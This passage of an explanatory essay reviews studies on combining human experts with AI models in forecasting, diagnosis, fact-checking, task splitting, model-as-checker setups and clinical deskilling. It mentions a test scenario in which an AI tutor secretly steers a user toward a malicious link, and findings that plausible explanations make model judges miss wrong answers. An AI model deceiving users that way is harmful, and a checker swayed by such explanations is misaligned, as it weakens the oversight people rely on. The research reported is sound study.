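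The tournament is only indirect evidence for that warning, because the researchers combined the rankings afterwards and the investor never saw the model's forecasts or chose where to disagree with them. A formula that gives a strong and a weak forecaster similar influence will often perform at a level between theirs.

The human forecasters also look better when judged by how much money their top five projects raised. The projects raised between $10 and nearly $482,000, so an investor mainly needs to find the few big successes. The managers' combined ranking scored only 0.19, but its top five raised 85 per cent as much as the best possible five. The best investor's top five raised 50 per cent as much. With so few projects, one or two large successes can decide this result.

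Combining judgements worked much better in medicine. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, 2,133 written cases that doctors had diagnosed on an online platform. A program merged the doctors' and models' ranked lists of diagnoses, giving more weight to higher-ranked diagnoses and to sources with a better record. Adding a single doctor's list to any model's list improved accuracy, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average doctor. Adding one of the two best models to a group of doctors helped more than adding another doctor.

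The doctors and models made different mistakes. When a model's list left out the right diagnosis, an individual doctor had included it 30 to 38 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The type of question also helped. There are thousands of possible diagnoses, so two sources that are both wrong often name different diseases, whereas on a yes-or-no question they would always give the same answer. Sources that are right name the same disease, so the right diagnosis collects more support when the lists are merged.

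The best model gained least from the doctors' input and the worst gained most, so the benefit may be smaller with today's models. Zöller and colleagues also treat the gains they measured as an upper bound, because the platform's editors may have favoured cases with teaching value over routine ones. No doctor saw the merged lists before making a final diagnosis, so the study shows how much the two sources could achieve together, but not whether a physician would follow the merged list.

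### Asking people only about doubtful cases

A formula that always includes the expert uses her time even when the model is almost certainly right. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) used people's answers only where an AI system was unsure. The task was to check whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The AI system was right 87.7 per cent of the time, and the majority verdict of the human raters was right 80.6 per cent of the time.

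The raters were not professional fact-checkers and were less accurate than the checker overall, but they did better on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 per cent or lower, at 71.3 per cent against 60.5. Using their verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent, or to 91.3 per cent when the raters could also see the search results and quotations the checker had found, but not its verdict.

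Showing individual raters only the evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent on doubtful sentences that the checker had judged correctly, and did not reliably change it on those the checker had judged incorrectly. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict helped more when the checker was right, but made raters significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

In a later round, when the raters had more practice, showing them evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the checker's full output with its confidence made them less accurate. A firm that tests such a system on newly trained staff may therefore need to test it again a few months later.

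This approach also works only if the model's confidence shows where people would do better. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried it with GPT-5-mini and members of the public on questions ranging from reading comprehension to graduate-level science. The model alone was right 68.9 per cent of the time and the best combination 69.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions, so even always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have raised accuracy to about 78 per cent.

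In some of the tests, the task was to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The model's confidence on these was about the same whether it was right or wrong, so it was no help in identifying the cases that needed a person. Specialists might have been right more often on the science questions, but they would still have needed some other way to know when to step in.

### Who answers first

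Experts may adopt the model's answer if they see it first, or stick to their own if they answer first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders with 70 American doctors, using the same cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues. Both groups used a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its diagnoses with the doctor's and criticise each one.

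The doctors scored 75 per cent without the model, 82 per cent when they answered before consulting it, and 85 per cent when they saw its answer first. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the part of the score for the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the model's answer first did 8.9 points better, a statistically significant difference.

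Seeing the model's answer first probably did no harm here because the model was usually right. Alone, it averaged 87 per cent on these cases, so a doctor who leaned towards its answer would usually score higher. The same habit would lower her score on cases where the model does worse than she does. Having doctors answer first also has a practical advantage, because it leaves a record of how their answers changed after they consulted the model. After consulting it, doctors scored higher on the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lower in 12.

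In the trial, the model's second opinion also appeared to be influenced by the doctor's first. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the model along with the case. Everett and colleagues later checked 29 cases from each group. The model's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 14 cases when the doctor had answered first, and in one case when the model had answered first. The model had instructions to ignore the doctor's answers when forming its own. A hospital could prevent this problem by having the software record the model's answer before giving the model the doctor's.

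Both groups came closer to the model's own score than the doctors in the trial by Goh and colleagues. Everett and colleagues attribute this to their design, which made every doctor give the model the full case. Their participants were also more used to generative AI. In their trial 8 per cent had never used it, compared with 32 per cent in the earlier one. No group in the later trial used an ordinary chatbot, so the results cannot show how much of the improvement came from the design.

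### Splitting the task

An expert and a model could also divide a problem, each taking the parts they do better. Xu and colleagues tested a version of this on 122 questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence. The model split each question into parts, answered those where it had high confidence, passed the others to a person and assembled the final answer.

Splitting worked for factual questions that needed several separate look-ups, raising accuracy from 45 per cent for people working alone to 55 per cent. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 50 to 8 per cent, though there were only 12 of them. Over all 122 questions, accuracy was about 26 per cent with splitting, slightly below the 28 per cent for people working alone.

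The worst failures came from how the model divided the work. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link while they discussed gardening. People had to decide whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, but the model split the task into ten questions about subjects such as weeds and ground cover, and none about the tutor's behaviour. A lawyer who lets a model decide which parts of a contract need review takes a similar risk, because the model may never show her the part with the dangerous clause.

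Another group answered whole questions after seeing the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy was 38.3 per cent, about the same as the model's 37.7. They adopted a suggestion 77 per cent of the time when the model was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong. The suggestions improved accuracy mainly on questions the model got right, with no reliable improvement on those it got wrong.

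### A second model as a checker

If no colleague is free, an expert may ask a second model to check the first. Suppose each model is right on 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are unrelated, an answer they agree on is right 94 per cent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.43, an answer they agree on is right only about 87 per cent of the time. That correlation is the higher of the two estimates for the models tested on financial documents.

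The expert in the 100-case example is right only 65 per cent of the time, but her errors are unrelated to the model's. Her first answer matches the model's in 59 cases, and it is right in 52 of them, or 88 per cent. Her agreement is therefore about as strong a sign that the answer is right as agreement from a much more accurate second model. Zöller and colleagues found the same kind of overlap between models in medicine, where models agreed with each other on the leading diagnosis more often than they agreed with doctors. The difference was especially large when both were wrong.

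A model's explanation may also mislead a second model that is checking its answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images, including medical scans and charts. On average, the models rejected 42.4 per cent of wrong answers when no explanation was given, and 29.7 per cent when the same answers came with a short justification.

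The judges also rejected fewer right answers when they saw an explanation, 12.6 per cent compared with 23.3 per cent without one. The explanations made them more lenient without clearly changing their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, as happened with people in the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so a company that looked only at that figure could miss that the judges were catching fewer errors. But two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. Telling judges to be cautious, or to solve the question themselves first, gave limited protection that varied by model.

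A physician can reduce this risk by giving the second model only the patient's details and comparing its diagnosis with the first model's. She then learns whether the models agree, though not whether a particular step in the first model's reasoning is sound.

Zöller and colleagues suggest that a hospital ask for a second doctor's opinion only when the first doctor and the models disagree or the first doctor is unsure. In the 100-case example, a second doctor who settled all 41 disagreements would have to be right in more than 28 of them (68 per cent) for the final score to beat the model's 80. If the second doctor were only as accurate as the first, the final score would be about 79.

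### Keeping the skill to override

An expert can spot a model's mistake more easily if she can still work out the answer herself. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published evidence that doctors may lose some of this ability. They studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight growths during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. According to José Daniel Sánchez's review, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of unaided examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

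The study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to them, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the decline. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani cautioned against concluding that AI alone had reduced the doctors' skill.

A later trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of examinations before the AI and 27.2 per cent after its removal. For less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without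 it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was reliably better or worse after the AI's removal than before its introduction.

The Norwegian trial makes a large and general loss of skill less likely, but it does not rule out a moderate one. For experienced doctors, its confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. The trial also had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Both studies examined how well doctors spot growths on a screen, and the results may be a poor guide to what happens when a physician or lawyer reads a model's analysis every day. Neither study measured whether doctors could still tell when the AI was wrong.

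Even an expert who keeps all her skill will find it harder to override models correctly as they improve. If the model in the 100-case example became 95 per cent accurate and its errors remained unrelated to hers, her first answer would be right in about 9 per cent of the cases where they disagreed, down from 32 per cent. She would have to choose far more carefully when to override it, and would have fewer of its mistakes to learn from.

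A hospital can watch for a loss of skill by having doctors handle some cases without the model. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in Poland, it would need about 820 unaided examinations from before it introduced the model and about 820 from afterwards, so it would probably have to pool results from many doctors.
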